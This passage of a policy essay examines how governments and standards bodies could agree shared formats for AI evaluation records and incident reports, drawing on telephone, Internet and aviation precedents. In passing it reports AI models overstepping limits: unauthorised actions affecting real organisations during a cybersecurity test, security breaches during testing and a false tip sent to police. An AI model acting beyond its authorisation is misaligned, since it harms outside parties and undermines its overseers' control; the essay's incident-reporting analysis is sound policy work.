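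In other cases the victim's name is missing. Anthropic's October report did not name the organisations involved, partly at their request. Fortune notes that the company had disclosed another case in which a model submitted forms to an unnamed government website. A database editor with only these descriptions could easily merge that case with the Philadelphia tip, or list the tip twice, once from the company's report and once from the police statement.

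An identifier would prevent most of this. The first body to receive a report would issue a random number, and the developer would pass it to the victim and to every other authority it informed. A published version could omit the victim's name and keep the number. A code derived from the name would be less safe, because anyone could run the same calculation on a list of likely organisations and see which one matched.

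Victims who report before they know the developer will still create separate records. Registries could search for pairs of records with overlapping dates and the same affected party or system, and ask a person to check each likely match. Registries should link matching records instead of deleting one, so that they can undo a mistaken match.

Shared incident reports also need a rule on what counts as one event. On 4 August 2026 AISI, the British government institute, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covered the same test on 23 October. The actions took place in nine of 43 runs. Depending on whether the rule counts tests, reports or runs with unauthorised actions, this is one event, two or nine. One main record with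 nine numbered parts, one for each of those runs, is probably the clearest solution, because it preserves all the counts.

### Errors and gaps in existing databases

The OECD runs a public monitor that collects AI incidents from the news. Its entry on Anthropic's first three breaches, OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), illustrates several of these problems. This single entry covers breaches of three organisations, which Anthropic counted as three incidents, and is dated 1 September, although the breaches took place between April and July. A monthly count based on the monitor would therefore show one incident in September instead of three in the spring and summer, and would omit the fourth breach, from January. An AI system wrote the summary, and the OECD warns that the monitor's contents do not represent its official views.

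One entry cannot show how common such errors are, but human editors also struggle. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviews more than 750 incidents in another public database and two classification schemes applied to them. It finds that some kinds of incident are structurally ambiguous, and that editors cannot avoid uncertainty about causes, severity and the systems' technical details. Better forms would reduce this uncertainty only where somebody has the missing facts and is willing to supply them.

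Unreported incidents are harder to count. California legislators could not establish how well companies were following the state's law. Mission Local reported that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying. An empty register might mean that no incident met the definition, or that companies did not report those that did.

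Comparing two overlapping incident lists can give a rough estimate of how many incidents are missing from both. Suppose an official register contains 40 incidents, a press database contains 50, and 20 appear in both. The press database contains half of the official incidents (20 of 40). If it also contains half of all incidents, its 50 entries imply a total of about 100. The two lists together contain 70 different incidents, so about 30 are in neither.

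This method depends on accurate matching. If the registries recognised only ten of the 20 shared incidents because of poor records, the same calculation would give a total of 200, and the estimate of missing incidents would rise from 30 to 120. The method also assumes that an incident in one list is no more likely than any other to be in the second. Dramatic incidents tend to attract both regulators and journalists, which makes the estimate too low. Quiet cases, like the Philadelphia tip that the police had filed as spam, are the most likely to be missing from both lists.

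## Which bodies could agree AI standards across rival jurisdictions

A developer could start using a common evaluation record or incident form immediately, but regulators in other countries would have no reason to accept it. They are more likely to accept a text from a body in which they have a say. Two of the main candidates include both China and the United States, but one takes about three years to produce a standard, and some large American companies have left the other. The quickest government body does not include China.

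| Body | Who decides | Time | Legal force | China and the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITU-T | Governments, with companies taking part | Two or three months once a draft is ready | None by itself | Both are members |
| ISO/IEC SC 42 | National standards bodies | About three years | None by itself | Both are members |
| CEN and CENELEC | European national standards bodies | 41 months for the first AI Act standard | Some, once the EU cites the standard | Neither is a member |
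| International Network | Government institutes, by consensus | Seven months for its first guidance | None | United States only |
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | No fixed period | None | Its founders are all American |

The ITU-T figure looks short because it leaves out the drafting, which can take years.

### Governments at the ITU

The ITU has 194 member governments. Companies and universities can pay to join its standards arm, ITU-T, where study groups draft Recommendations much as they did in the CCIF.

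Most technical drafts at the ITU follow a fast procedure. Once the study group agrees that a draft is ready, members have four weeks to comment, and it becomes a Recommendation if nobody raises a substantial objection. Drafts that affect regulation or policy follow a slower procedure. The ITU consults governments for about three months, and only governments can approve the text. A single government can block the draft by opposing it at the final meeting.

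A file format for evaluation records could probably take the fast route, but a form for reporting incidents to regulators might have to take the slow one, where any government at the meeting could veto it.

The ITU is still working out which AI standards the world needs. Its *AI Standards for Global Impact*, a report on its 2025 discussions, lists the lack of unified standards among the obstacles to AI testing. It also finds no clear international consensus on how "AI agents" differ from "agentic AI", so two countries could classify the same system differently in incident reports.

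Money and politics also limit what the ITU can do. Its AI activities need additional funding, which it has requested from its Council, according to ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026). The Council, made up of 48 governments, runs the organisation between Plenipotentiary Conferences. ITU explains that all members set its direction for four years at these conferences. Internet Society's *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026) dates the latest one, in Doha, to 9–27 November 2026. In preparation, the EU agreed to defend a human-rights-based model of governance in which companies and civil society take part alongside governments, according to the Council of the EU's *Proponowane podejście UE* (2026).

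*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), a policy paper, repeats the criticism that the ITU's lax procedures let through poor or politically motivated proposals, and says this led some major American companies to leave. The paper describes the ISO and IEC as more promising for AI. An ITU Recommendation on evaluation records would be of little use if the companies with the most records had not helped write it.

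### National standards bodies in SC 42

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint committee on AI, SC 42. Its members are national standards bodies, some of them private. The American member, ANSI, provides the secretariat, and the committee first met in Beijing in 2018. Developers take part by sending experts to their national delegations.

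Each national body has one vote. An international standard needs the support of two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against it. If 30 members vote, eight can block a text, so China or the United States would need seven allies to do so.

ISO standards usually take about three years from proposal to publication, and committees normally revise them every five years, although SC 42 can start a revision sooner. On this schedule, a format proposed in 2026 would be published in 2029 and stay unchanged until about 2034. SC 42 also depends on its members to propose work, as Singapore did with the specification on testing generative AI.

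ISO and IEC fund their work partly by selling standards, while ITU-T gives its Recommendations away. A large laboratory could easily afford the price, but it would matter more to a small hospital or a volunteer-run software project that might need to read an incident form only once.

### From safety institutes to measurement science

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Government institutes or similar offices represent its ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Developers are not members, but they joined the discussions in San Diego in December 2025 and in Seoul in July 2026.

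The members changed the network's name and mandate at San Diego, and the United Kingdom became Coordinator. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* presents this as a move away from a narrower concern with institutional safety frameworks. But the new remit is narrower in another sense, because it covers how to measure what an AI system does and apparently leaves each government to decide which results are too dangerous.

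American policy had already moved in the same direction. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told CAISI, NIST's centre for AI standards, to develop guidelines on AI security and help industry write voluntary standards. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says CAISI takes part in the Network to further technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". CAISI will also keep advocating for US interests and for international approaches that reflect "gold-standard measurement science".

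NIST evidently sees no conflict between these aims. Much of the technical advice, such as the rule that evaluators should report uncertainty, applies equally well in China and the United States. But a Chinese regulator would find it hard to adopt a text that its American sponsors describe as a means of countering authoritarian influence.

In February 2026 the Network published eight points of agreement and five open questions. The members agreed that evaluators should be transparent about their methods, decide what they are testing before they begin, and check their results for serious problems even when resources are short. Reports should describe each evaluation separately and make the main findings clear to non-specialists. Evaluators should also consider different languages and cultures, because a safeguard that works in English may fail in Swahili.

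Besides the disagreement over report templates, four questions remained open:

- whether an evaluation needs a risk model, meaning a theory of how the thing it measures could lead to harm
- what to test first when money and time are limited
- which information to share
- how to test a whole AI system and not only the model inside it

AISI reports that by July three members had each published an answer to one of these questions. The French institute advised evaluators to identify the decision the results would inform, and to start with light tests that show whether a closer look is worthwhile. Canada's institute wrote about sharing information. Singapore's recommended realistic test environments for whole systems, and measures that reflect both a system's result and how it reached it. Each paper gives its own institute's views, not the Network's. AISI lists no such paper on risk models or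 on templates, though the template question matters most for a shared evaluation record.

The Network completed its first guidance only about seven months after the San Diego meeting. It had few members to satisfy and an American draft to build on, and the guidance is voluntary.

### What the developers want

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The non-profit publishes technical reports on testing and managing the risks of advanced models. Its members could include a common record in their own reports without waiting for any government.

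The Forum would prefer the official standard to come from SC 42. In September 2025 it commented on an outline from NIST's Zero Drafts project, which writes early versions of standards for other bodies to develop. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) argued that general-purpose models need separate guidance, in an appendix, because nobody can list in advance everything they might do. It contrasted them with software that looks for pneumonia in X-rays, which is fairly simple to specify a test for because its inputs and outputs are limited and its risks are well understood. The Forum wanted the guidance to extend the existing ISO/IEC standards, not replace them.

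It also asked for the standard to cover marginal risk in more detail. Marginal risk is the danger a model adds to what people can already do with other tools. Suppose a novice completes a dangerous laboratory task 20% of the time with a search engine and 24% of the time with a new model. The marginal risk is 4 percentage points, which usefully excludes the 20% that the model is not responsible for. But if each developer compares its new model with the previous one, five successive models could each add 4 points and together double the success rate to 40%, without any single increase looking alarming. A standard that allowed developers to report marginal risk would need to set a fixed baseline.

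OpenAI's 2026 statement *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* would give governments a larger role. It calls for a lasting American framework and a stronger CAISI. Other nations would develop compatible safety frameworks, trusted channels for sharing findings about risk, and coordinated responses to incidents. A network of capable national institutions would then agree on methods and accept one another's evidence. The statement does not mention China.

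OpenAI also helped found the Appia Foundation, which the Linux Foundation hosts. Appia is meant to turn international standards into detailed criteria that outside assessors can check. OpenAI lists nine standards groups and similar forums in which it takes part, including Appia, SC 42 and the Frontier Model Forum. A company active in so many forums can press for its preferred text wherever opposition is weakest. Smaller developers and most civil society groups cannot afford to do this.

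### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

The EU has the most developed method of giving a voluntary standard legal force. The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two private standards organisations, to write a standard that supports a particular law. The Commission then checks whether the text matches the law and, if it does, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The text is then a harmonised standard with legal effect, and a company that follows it has a "presumption of conformity". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the authorities must then prove that the company does not comply.

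Suppose two companies sell software that screens job applicants, which the AI Act classes as high-risk. The first follows the harmonised standard on quality management, so a regulator who doubts its procedures has to show why they are inadequate. The second designed its own procedures, which may be just as good, but it has to show that they are adequate. The standard is voluntary, but most companies would need a strong reason to ignore it.

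CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. Experts join through the national standards bodies of European countries, so foreign companies with European offices can generally take part. The national bodies vote on the drafts, and anyone in a member country can comment at the public enquiry stage. The Commission had seven officials registered as observers, who could advise on the law but not vote or write the text.

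The system is only partly open to outside scrutiny. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that the committee's online platform shows which national body appointed an expert but not who employs them. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, had complained that large technology companies dominated the work. The Commission replied that, in a survey by one of the committee's task groups, more than half the experts came from civil society, public authorities or universities, or were independent. Outsiders cannot easily check either claim, and an "independent" expert may be a consultant with clients in the industry. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

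Two court rulings make secrecy matter more here than in an ordinary standards committee. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and in 2024 it found an overriding public interest in giving people access to them. The Commission accepts this for standards it has cited but argues that it may keep drafts and minutes confidential because they have no legal effect.

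An international standard does not automatically gain legal effect under the EU's AI Act. CEN can adopt ISO standards whole under the Vienna Agreement, and SC 42 already had a standard for managing AI in an organisation, ISO/IEC 42001. But the Commission compared it with the Act and judged it unsuitable, partly because "risk" means different things in the two. In ISO management standards it generally means effects on an organisation's own objectives, while in the Act it means harm to people's health, safety and rights. China, the United States and Europe could therefore agree on a text in SC 42 that had no legal effect in the EU.

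Procurement is a simpler route. A health ministry can use its contracts to require every supplier of AI software to provide a standard evaluation record. This needs no new law, but it reaches only companies that want the ministry's business.

Trade rules bind governments rather than companies. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, members, including China, the United States and the EU, must base their technical regulations on relevant international standards unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate. That exception gives members considerable room to depart from international standards, as the Commission's verdict on ISO/IEC 42001 suggests. The agreement covers goods but not services, so it may not apply to a model that customers use over the internet.

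### The European timetable

The Commission requested the AI standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament research service's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Commission officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with the level of technical detail and with how the standards fitted together.

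In autumn 2025 CEN and CENELEC took emergency measures. They postponed new AI proposals that the Commission had not requested and told JTC 21 to let small groups of its active experts finish the delayed texts, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from ETUC, the European trade union confederation. They also allowed a standard to skip the final vote if countries had supported it at the enquiry stage, in which case comments from the enquiry would have to wait for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned this could undermine consensus.

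Only one standard has reached the end of the process. EN 18286 covers quality management for companies that provide high-risk AI systems.

| Stage of EN 18286 | Date |
|---|---|
| Commission's request | May 2023 |
| Public enquiry | 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026 |
| Close of the formal vote | 11 June 2026 |
| Adoption | 12 July 2026 |
| Citation in the Official Journal | 14 October 2026 |

Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* gives the enquiry dates, iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) gives the date of the vote, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives the last two dates. The standard went to a formal vote, so it evidently did not use the shortcut.

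The Commission asked for standards in ten areas, including risk management, cybersecurity and human oversight, and nine still had no cited standard in October 2026. The EU responded by delaying the law's rules for high-risk systems, which were to apply from August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products such as machinery. The European Parliament approved the change by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

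Even the new dates leave little time. EN 18286 took 349 days from the start of its enquiry to citation. At that pace, a standard would have to enter its enquiry by 18 December 2026 to be cited by the time the first rules apply. Skipping the formal vote would save some time. For EN 18286, the vote closed 140 days after the enquiry ended, though the committee needed part of that period to deal with comments.

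None of this work specifically covers frontier models. By October 2026 the Commission had not asked for a standard on general-purpose models and instead directed developers to the code of practice, which brings no presumption of conformity. If it requested a standard in December 2026 and the work took as long as it did for EN 18286, the standard would gain legal effect in about May 2030. The Commission can write its own "common specifications" for AI when standards are late or inadequate. It told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so for high-risk systems, but would reconsider if the finished standards fell short.

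### Who should lead

China favours the established international bodies. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 called on countries to work through the ITU, ISO and IEC to speed up technical standards for AI. Premier Li Qiang also proposed a new world organisation for AI cooperation, which China wants to base in Shanghai. China has a vote in all three established bodies and would presumably have considerable influence in the new one. The American government puts more effort into CAISI and the Network, which China does not belong to.

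*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* suggests dividing the work among three groups of countries, with safety institutes active in each:

| Group | Speed of response | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 11 signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration, including the United States, the EU and Japan | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
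| The United States and China, possibly with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| The broad membership of SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpreting how models work |

The proposal to start with incident plans for the United States and China is sensible. The two governments could agree on what to tell each other after an accident without agreeing on how capable models should be allowed to become. The low rating for SC 42's expertise is harder to accept, since OpenAI and other companies can send specialists. The paper also relies on institutes that can represent safety in all three groups, but it dates from before the Network dropped "safety" from its name, and CAISI now has a different mandate.

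In *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) propose a standing group of independent researchers to write evaluation standards and keep them up to date. They argue that fixed standards could do harm in such a fast-changing field. They would start in the EU, which was then the only jurisdiction that required evaluations of general-purpose models. One of their four aims is portability, which means another institution can run the same test on its own equipment with little extra work.

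The taskforce could sit within the AI Act's scientific panel or its advisory forum. CEN has a permanent seat on the forum, which would link the taskforce to ISO through the Vienna Agreement. A text written there could enter European practice fairly quickly, but American and Chinese institutions would have no vote on it.

A text could also pass through several of these bodies in turn. The Network might draft an evaluation record in seven months, the time its first guidance took. A national standards body could then propose it to SC 42, where China would have a vote and the work would take about three years. If CEN voted on the text at the same time, the Commission could cite it roughly three months after adoption, as it did with EN 18286. This would take almost four years in total, and China would first see the text after the Network's members had settled the draft.

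## Where the telephone precedent fits AI and where it fails

The case for using the telephone committee as a model for AI rests on five premises:

1. Exchanges in different countries could not handle dialled calls until they shared signalling rules.
2. Administrations with different interests agreed on those rules through a committee that could not compel them.
3. Their agreement brought automatic calling forward.
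4. AI evaluations and incident reports need shared rules for similar reasons.
5. Governments and AI developers could reach agreement in a similar way.

If all five hold, governments and developers should settle common formats first, through a body like the ITU, and build their cooperation on them.

Exchanges needed common rules for calls through third countries, but two neighbours could dial each other under a private arrangement, as London and Paris did in 1963. Private arrangements multiply as the network grows, which is a good reason to want a standard but does not show that direct service had to wait for one.

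Administrations also agreed without compulsion. They chose one system for normal transit traffic, where a mismatch would have done the most harm. The 1954 compromise may have made agreement easier, because it let them keep both systems.

The claim that the standard sped up automation is weaker, because war, scarce circuits and unfinished charging arrangements explain much of the delay. Some administrations seem to have waited for the decision before buying equipment, so the standard probably helped. But the telephone record does not support the argument that cooperation on AI cannot begin until everyone uses the same form.

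### Choosing a signal and admitting a failure

Whether the AI premises hold depends partly on what each party gains by cooperating. Suppose two administrations, A and B, must each buy a signalling system for a shared route. A prefers a one-frequency system and B prefers a two-frequency system. Each cell of the table shows A's benefit, then B's, in arbitrary units.

| | B buys one-frequency | B buys two-frequency |
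|---|---|---|
| A buys one-frequency | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |
| A buys two-frequency | 0, 0 | 2, 4 |

Game theorists call this a coordination game. Once both sides have the same system, neither gains by switching alone, because it would lose all the benefit. The agreement therefore needs no enforcement, which helps explain why non-binding recommendations could work.

Choosing a standard is the hard part. If A and B bought without consulting each other, the only stable way to choose at random would be for each to pick its favourite two-thirds of the time. They would match in only four cases out of nine and average 1.33 units each. In a committee, even the side that gives way gets 2 units, which is more than it would average by choosing at random.

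The 1954 rule for direct routes offered another solution, which was to let each side choose the system for its own outgoing calls. Each side then gets 4 units on half the traffic and 2 on the other half, an average of 3. This is better than using the other side's system for all calls as long as the second set of equipment costs less than 1 unit.

Suppose two AI developers each find in a test that their newest model leaks private data. Each can publish the result or say nothing.

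| | B publishes | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| A publishes | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A stays silent | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If A and B both publish, they learn from each other's failures, neither looks worse than the other, and each gets 3 units. If only one publishes, it loses customers to its rival and gets 0, while the rival gets 5. If neither publishes, each gets 1. In this prisoner's dilemma, each does better by staying silent whatever the other does, so both stay silent and get 1 unit each, although both would prefer to get 3.

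A shared form hardly changes the result. If it reduced the burden of publishing by half a unit, A would get 3.5 from publishing and 5 from silence, or 0.5 and 1, and would still say nothing. A penalty could change A's decision if the expected penalty were more than 2 units, the most A can gain by silence. If regulators discovered one hidden result in five, the penalty itself would have to exceed 10 units.

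AI developers who deal with each other for years might also keep publishing test results as long as their rivals did. But they would have to notice when a rival stopped, which is difficult if nobody outside that company knows a test was run.

These numbers are only illustrative, and companies sometimes disclose failures. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about its model's false tip, and OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, though only after the victim had made the breach public. Companies have less reason to stay silent when the facts are likely to come out anyway, or when customers value candour. The dilemma is most serious for failures that only the developer can see.

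For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, using fairness in language models as their case study. The paper makes a similar distinction: companies readily adopt standards that let products or organisations work together, but usually need pressure from regulators, customers or public opinion to adopt standards that reduce harm to others. It found little demand for the first type in AI, because models from different companies seldom need to connect.

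Government institutes and developers may have different incentives to use a common evaluation record. Two institutes that want to compare results both gain from using it, but a developer may prefer a vague record that hides how many attempts its model needed. The telephone precedent therefore supports a voluntary format among institutes much better than it supports voluntary disclosure by developers.

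### A mismatch that nobody notices

Calls failed when telephone exchanges' signals did not match, but two laboratories can evaluate a model with different settings and both get plausible scores, so the mismatch can go unnoticed. For example, a difference in settings might raise a model's success rate from 20% to 25%. If the laboratories test separate samples of tasks, each needs about 1,100 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting that increase at the usual 5% significance level.

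Agreed definitions do not by themselves make results comparable. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the European Commission's 2011 definition of nanomaterials, which required at least half of a material's particles to measure between 1 and 100 nanometres. Different measuring techniques gave conflicting classifications of identical materials. A project from 2013 to 2018 analysed more than 40 techniques and wrote common procedures. Two AI laboratories could likewise agree on what counts as a successful cyberattack and still disagree about how often a model succeeds.

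A defender of the precedent can answer that telephone engineers also had measurement problems and used SFERT, the master reference system, to deal with them.

AI laboratories could do something similar by regularly testing the same reference model. If one laboratory's score differed from the others' by more than chance would explain, that laboratory would know to check its settings. The reference would have to be an open-weight model, so that each laboratory could keep an unchanged copy. Laboratories would also need to replace it occasionally, since a model that fails every new test is no use for comparing laboratories.

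### Competitors and suppliers

Telephone administrations did not compete for one another's subscribers. Better service in Paris gave people in London more reason to call there, and both administrations earned money from the calls. An AI developer, by contrast, may gain customers when a rival's model looks unsafe.

Government AI institutes are more like the old telephone administrations. Most countries in the International Network have one, and none loses customers by sharing its methods. But an administration ran its own exchanges, whereas an institute usually needs a developer's permission to test an unreleased model. Even if institutes agree on how to record their results, they may not be able to get all the results they want.

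*The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack* (Yoo, 2026) offers a better reason to expect developers to cooperate. Many AI products pass through a chain of companies that supply data, train a general model, adapt it and sell the finished service. Yoo, a law professor, calls standards "enabling infrastructure" because they settle which company does what, define what the companies pass to each other, and let each check the others' work. They also give companies a basis for reviewing how a product performs after release.

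The telephone precedent fits a chain of organisations using the same AI model better than it fits two rival developers. Suppose a hospital buys an AI medical assistant from a small firm that has adapted a large developer's model. The firm needs to know how the developer tested the original, and the hospital needs to know whether those tests still apply. The evaluation record has to make sense to each organisation in turn, like a signal passing through a transit exchange.

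Yoo wants AI standards to cover required performance, training data, testing methods, protection against attacks and acceptable risk. Different industries would probably have different standards. A standard for automated driving, for example, covers seven common traffic situations. It separates 23 attributes that an inspection can verify from six that only real-world use can demonstrate.

Yoo also argues that standards should compare risk with the realistic alternative, such as a competent human driver for a self-driving car, not with perfection. This is sensible, but an incident report would still need to record the harm itself so that someone else could make the comparison later.

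Yoo admits that voluntary standards can fall under the control of large companies or start a race to the bottom, but he thinks government rules have the same weaknesses. His argument also depends on buyers who can insist on good information. The Philadelphia police had bought nothing from Anthropic, so they could not have demanded a report as a condition of sale. Commercial pressure is therefore more likely to produce evaluation records than reports of harm to outsiders.

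### Models that change before the standard does

System No. 4 stayed in the CCITT's published specifications for more than 30 years. By contrast, an AI model can change within weeks, and a test that was too hard for every model can become too easy within a year.

European rules for environmental data show how a detailed standard can become outdated. The 2007 specifications assumed fixed data sets. Faveri and colleagues report that the Netherlands later had to build costly software to connect them with live air-quality monitoring. Spain spent €48 million converting its land records, but the new format worked badly with modern cloud systems.

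Roberts and Ziosi propose that established standards bodies concentrate on "trailing-edge" issues, where experts already broadly agree, while AI institutes and industry groups write the detailed specifications for "leading-edge" work. For example, an international standard might require evaluators to explain their methods and report uncertainty, and an institute might specify how to test a new kind of agent.

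The interviews suggest that this division also arises because some questions depend on local law or values. The US four-fifths rule for hiring flags possible discrimination when a protected group's selection rate is below 80% of the most favoured group's. One interviewee said that a system following this rule would be illegal to use in Britain.

Another interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the standards process, longer than ISO's quickest standards take to develop. Large technology companies can pay people to work on standards full-time, while civil society groups may struggle to spare a few hours a week.

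Fairness is unusually contentious, and the paper does not present its case as representative. Governments can agree to record the number of attempts without agreeing on what makes hiring fair. Fields for the model version, attempts and token budget look ready to standardise now. Standards for completely describing an agent's software, or for counting incidents that involve several agents, probably need more experience first.

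Even a short form should leave room for additions. The designers of System No. 5 left few spare signals for later services. An AI format could avoid that problem with numbered versions and optional fields, as long as older software can ignore fields it does not recognise.

### Shared forms and secret tests

The telephone committee could publish its signals and the system would still work, but AI evaluators have to keep some tasks secret so that models aren't trained on them and people can't misuse them.

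This is a serious objection to sharing complete evaluations, but not to using a common format for reporting them. A laboratory could publish its settings and results while keeping the tasks secret. It could also publish a digital fingerprint of the task file, a short code that would show later whether anyone had changed the file, though not whether the tasks were any good.

An outside laboratory still cannot repeat a test it has not seen. A trusted institute could solve this by keeping the tasks and running them on models from several developers, much as the Paris laboratory kept SFERT for the administrations. Rival governments might refuse to submit unreleased models to such an institute, so the form could be international even if the most sensitive tests remained national.

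### Which of the committee's methods to copy

The CCIF specified how telephone exchanges should signal to each other but let each country's manufacturer decide how to build the equipment. AI institutes could similarly agree on which fields a record should contain without prescribing the tests.

Institutes could also compare rival forms before choosing one. Ten laboratories might each complete two forms for the same evaluations, in random order, and exchange them. The recipients would try to repeat the tests and count how often missing information stopped them. A similar trial of incident forms could measure how many reports investigators correctly matched to the same event.

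A trial of two incident forms should avoid two weaknesses of the telephone trials. Both forms should be in use for the same period, whereas the two telephone systems were used for different periods. The trial should also include difficult cases, which for incident forms would be events involving several companies and countries. The telephone trials left out public calls through third countries.

AI institutes could also copy the committee by having neutral staff analyse the results, but the staff would need data on use as well as failures. Ten incidents in a thousand uses is a far higher rate than ten in a billion, even if the incident reports are identical.

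Tolerating more than one standard is safer in some parts of a format than in others. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that several classification schemes can usefully describe the same event, since one might classify the technical cause and another the harm. But legal definitions determine who must report, so countries eventually have to reconcile them.

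### OSI and the Internet

Computer networking offers a more direct comparison between writing the standard first and building the system first. The dispute between these approaches began partly with the CCITT. According to *OSI*, Andrew Russell's history in IEEE Spectrum, an international group of researchers proposed a common network design to the committee in 1975, and the committee rejected it as too risky and untested. The group's chairman, Vint Cerf, then joined the US Defense Department's research agency, where he and Robert Kahn directed work on the Internet's protocols, TCP/IP.

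Other members of the group turned to ISO, which began work in 1977 on Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a comprehensive set of standards for connecting computers. Many computer engineers wanted to send each packet of data separately, while the telephone engineers preferred to establish a path first, as for a call. The delegates kept both designs as options, which made OSI larger and more complicated. The CCIF had also kept two designs in 1954, but it had only a few signals to standardise and a clear rule for who could choose between them.

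OSI had powerful supporters. Almost every government opposed adopting the Internet and regarded it as a non-standard American technology, according to the Internet Hall of Fame's *Untold Internet* (2015). In 1988, even the US Commerce Department ordered federal agencies to buy OSI-compliant computers after August 1990.

By then, TCP/IP had been in daily use for years. The Defense Department had paid researchers to include it in popular operating systems, and on 1 January 1983 its research agency made contractors switch to it if they wanted to stay connected. Companies could use the protocols for free but had to buy the OSI standards from ISO in single paper copies. The OSI project ended in the mid-1990s.

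Russell blames OSI's failure largely on its openness, which gave every interested party a chance to delay the work. In *OSI*, a response to Russell on an Internet history mailing list, Chiappa (2013) puts more weight on TCP/IP's head start. A network with more users is more useful to join, so an early lead tends to grow. Faveri and colleagues credit the US government's adoption of TCP/IP and its purchasing power. The 1988 order complicates that explanation, because it favoured OSI. The government evidently achieved more by paying for working software and moving an existing network to it than by telling agencies what to buy.

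The Internet's designers also had fewer people to satisfy. *A revolution in Internet point-of-view* (Crocker, 2026) quotes a message summarising Russell's later argument that they had only one customer, the Defense Department. The five transatlantic telephone partners had a similar advantage with System No. 5. The telephone precedent therefore includes a system that was put into practice first and succeeded, as well as one, System No. 2, that was standardised first and never used.

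Internet engineers later wrote practical use into their formal rules. *Reducing the Standards Track to Two Maturity Levels* (Housley, Crocker and Burger, 2011) allows a specification to become an Internet Standard only if at least two independently written versions work together and are in widespread use. Most specifications never reach that level and remain "proposed standards".

An AI evaluation format could be tested in a similar way. Two laboratories that had not worked together would each try to repeat the other's evaluation from the record alone. The format would pass if their results differed by no more than chance would explain. This test would provide some of the warning that engineers got automatically when a telephone call failed.

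Starting with practice can leave early choices that are hard to change. TCP/IP's designers did not anticipate some limits on network addresses. Engineers defined a new version in 1996, but it carried only about 1% of Internet traffic in 2013, according to IEEE Spectrum. A popular evaluation tool could similarly spread a bad rule for counting tokens that is hard to replace.

A practical compromise would be to start with a working format and standardise it after several laboratories had used it. Roberts and Ziosi describe an ISO and IEC procedure that lets outside organisations submit specifications for approval. They warn that it is still slow relative to AI development and gives companies more opportunity to control the result. This approach would suit evaluation records better than incident reports, because companies adopted Internet protocols to connect with other users and have no comparable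 reason to report their own failures.

### Aviation as a model for incident reports

International aviation offers a closer precedent for AI incident reporting than telephone signalling does. Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, sets rules for investigating accidents in the 193 member states of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). According to IATA, the airlines' trade association, a state must publish a preliminary report within 30 days and a final report later.

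*A Practical Approach to using Supervised Machine Learning Models to Classify Aviation* (2025) explains that the sole aim of aviation investigations is to prevent future accidents. "Accident" has a fairly clear definition, but investigators often disagree over what counts as a "serious incident". Decades of international practice have not removed this uncertainty, and AI regulators face a similar one.

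*Beyond Training* (2026) draws on work by the legal scholar Chatzipanagiotis to recommend two features of the aviation system. Reports should be separate from decisions about liability, and investigators should be independent of both operators and regulators. Without these separations, operators tend to suppress reports, or regulators tend to politicise them.

In the disclosure game, separating reports from liability reduces what a developer loses by reporting. If legal protection and confidential handling added more than 2 units to each payoff for reporting, each developer would do better to report whether or not its rivals did. Developers could still be required to compensate victims, because a court could use other evidence. But the people affected by an incident should still have access to the report, or confidentiality would repeat the problem in Philadelphia.

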